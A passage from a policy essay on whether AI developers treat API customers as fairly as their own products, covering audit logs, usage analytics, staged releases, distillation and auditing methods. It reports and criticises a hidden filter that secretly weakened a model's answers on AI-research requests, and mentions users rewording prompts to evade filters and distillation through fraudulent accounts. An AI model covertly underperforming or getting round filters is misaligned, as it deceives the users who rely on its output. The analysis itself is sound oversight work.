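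Keeping a customer's prompts in the customer's own storage is an improvement on a bare promise. If an Anthropic product manager tried to browse a month of a coding company's prompts, the coding company's audit log should record the attempt. Anthropic also could not secretly change the access rules.

The arrangement provides less evidence about what happens to the data before it reaches storage. The model has to process each prompt to answer it, and Anthropic's monitoring software has to process it again. Anthropic also needs token counts to bill customers. Customers can see who opens the stored copy, but they can't see everything the software calculates or where it sends the results.

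A developer could use automated analysis to learn from its customers' traffic without any employee reading the prompts. Anthropic has a tool called Clio that extracts statistics from large numbers of conversations without showing anyone the individual ones. In one analysis of Anthropic's own products, about 1.4% of Claude Code sessions showed negative emotion, and the most common cause, accounting for 34.7% of those sessions, was Claude acting without the user's permission. Anyone designing a coding tool could use that finding. There is no sign that Anthropic has used Clio to study its API customers' products, but a developer that ran such a tool on a legal software company's traffic could learn where the product failed most often. A firewall should therefore cover summaries and statistics as well as prompts, as Amazon's European commitments do for sellers' data.

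Confidential computing could solve part of the problem by hiding prompts from the developer's staff while the model processes them. The monitoring software would have to run in the same protected environment, and an independent expert would have to check that it sent out only warnings about misuse. Customers would still depend on the developer's honesty about billing data and anything its engineers learned while working in a customer's offices.

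### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Almost every equal-access rule needs an exception for safety, and in June 2026 Anthropic showed how one could go wrong. It released Fable 5 on 9 June with filters for four kinds of request. Three covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If one of these three triggered, users received a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8.

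The fourth filter, which operated secretly, covered work on leading AI models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. According to the original description, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the user's request or adjusting the model's internal workings. These measures would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

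An outside audit would probably have missed this, because a random sample of 200 requests would have had only a 6% chance of including at least one that the filter weakened. Yet the effect on a few customers could have been large. If the organisations concerned had sent an average amount of traffic, the filter would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. They were probably heavier users than that, which would make the share lower. The public learned of the limits only because Anthropic had disclosed them, deep in a 319-page document.

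Critics objected to both the secrecy and the choice of target. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and writes Interconnects, asked why AI research was the only restricted field without a visible filter, and called the limits "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while holding others back, so the leading company would pull further ahead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told his followers that the policy strengthened the claim that talk of AI safety was an excuse for monopoly, Goldman reports. According to The Decoder, some developers feared that Anthropic might later restrict even basic features of AI-powered apps.

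Anthropic said it imposed the limits because it worried about speeding up other developers that might lack adequate safeguards, and because it already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. It later cited national security as well. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips.

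Anthropic's reason for hiding the filter was technical. People can see when they have triggered a visible filter, so they can reword a request until it gets through. To stop them, the developer has to make the filter broader, which blocks more innocent work. A hidden filter can be much narrower. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted this logic but thought Anthropic had made a serious mistake. He argued that visible limits would do less damage even if they triggered ten times as often, because with hidden ones every user who got a strange answer would suspect sabotage. That kind of suspicion also makes an equal-access promise worthless to the customers who rely on it.

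Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The filter now visibly switches users to Opus 4.8, while the API refuses the request and returns a reason. Anthropic warned that the change would cause more false alarms.

The new policy still treats the API differently from Anthropic's own apps. In the apps, a user whose request triggers a filter automatically gets an answer from Opus 4.8. An API customer gets a refusal unless it has written software to handle this or switched on automatic fallback. A coding company that did neither would look less reliable than Anthropic's app, even though both used the same model and filter. The company can fix this in its settings, but an equal-access pledge should cover default settings as well as models.

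### Staged releases and distillation

Safety can also justify giving some customers a model before others. The Trump administration has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, with customer-by-customer approval, according to 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese-language article relaying The Information's reporting. Anthropic initially gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners that defend important software.

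If two security companies compete and only one receives approval, that company may gain months to improve its product. The developer could reduce the unfairness by publishing its criteria, explaining each refusal, and making its own product team wait until a reasonable number of outside customers have access. 龙 notes that developers need not weaken a model in the same way when it powers their own apps. Fable 5's filters do apply in Anthropic's apps, so this problem has not yet arisen there, but the standard terms don't rule it out.

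Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, well within what an ordinary customer might send. A developer therefore can't rely on volume to detect distillation, and may wrongly suspect legitimate customers.

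Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make cheaper versions of their own models. Harvey and Cursor have begun training their own models. A limit on distillation can protect the public from copied models that lack safeguards, but it also makes it harder for companies like these to train their own.

One defence that AI News recommends is to make outputs less useful for training without making them worse for paying customers. Customers would have difficulty checking whether the outputs had become worse. An auditor can identify a model much more reliably if the API reveals the probability the model assigned to each word, but Cai and colleagues note that several providers restricted access to such details after researchers used them to reconstruct hidden information about models. Because this data can also help someone copy a model, giving it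 to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement would be safer than publishing it.

### How an auditor could tell a safety limit from a commercial one

An auditor could start by checking whether the developer identified the danger in writing before it had a product to protect, which would make its explanation more believable. Anthropic did well here, since it discussed the risk of helping less careful AI developers in a February 2026 report, four months before it released Fable 5.

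The auditor could then ask who would qualify for an exemption. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards. A limit meant only to address that worry would let developers with good safeguards apply for full access, just as Anthropic planned to give vetted biologists access to abilities it withheld from the public. Anthropic announced no similar process for AI developers. That suggests a commercial motive alongside the safety one, although it might also reflect the difficulty of checking a rival's safeguards.

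It would also help to send identical requests from different accounts. If an auditor posed as a university, a hospital and a competitor of Claude Code to ask for help with the same chip design, and only the competitor received a weaker answer, the developer would have to explain why. It might have a good reason, since the danger of an answer can depend on who is asking. But it would struggle to find a safety reason for restricting a harmless request, such as one for help with a website's payment page.

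Internal records would provide better evidence than any of these tests. The auditor could see whether safety staff or the sales team had proposed the limit, what alternatives they considered, and whether anyone had estimated its effect on competitors. Labels can mislead, however. The heading "competitive use safeguards", which is still in the revised system card, may refer only to the ban in Anthropic's terms on building competing models, even though it sounds incriminating.

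On this evidence, the Fable 5 limits were probably imposed for both safety and commercial reasons, and Mowshowitz reached much the same view. Many safety limits will serve both purposes, because a leading developer that slows its rivals to protect the public also gains an advantage over them. A contract that allowed only limits imposed purely for safety would lead to disputes about managers' motives that would be hard to settle. It would be more practical to allow a safety limit only if the developer had written down the risk beforehand, applied the limit to its own product teams, told customers whenever it took effect, and reviewed it after a fixed period.

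The developer would not have to publish the details of its filters, which could help users evade them. It could instead show the exact rules to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement and has no interest in building a rival model.
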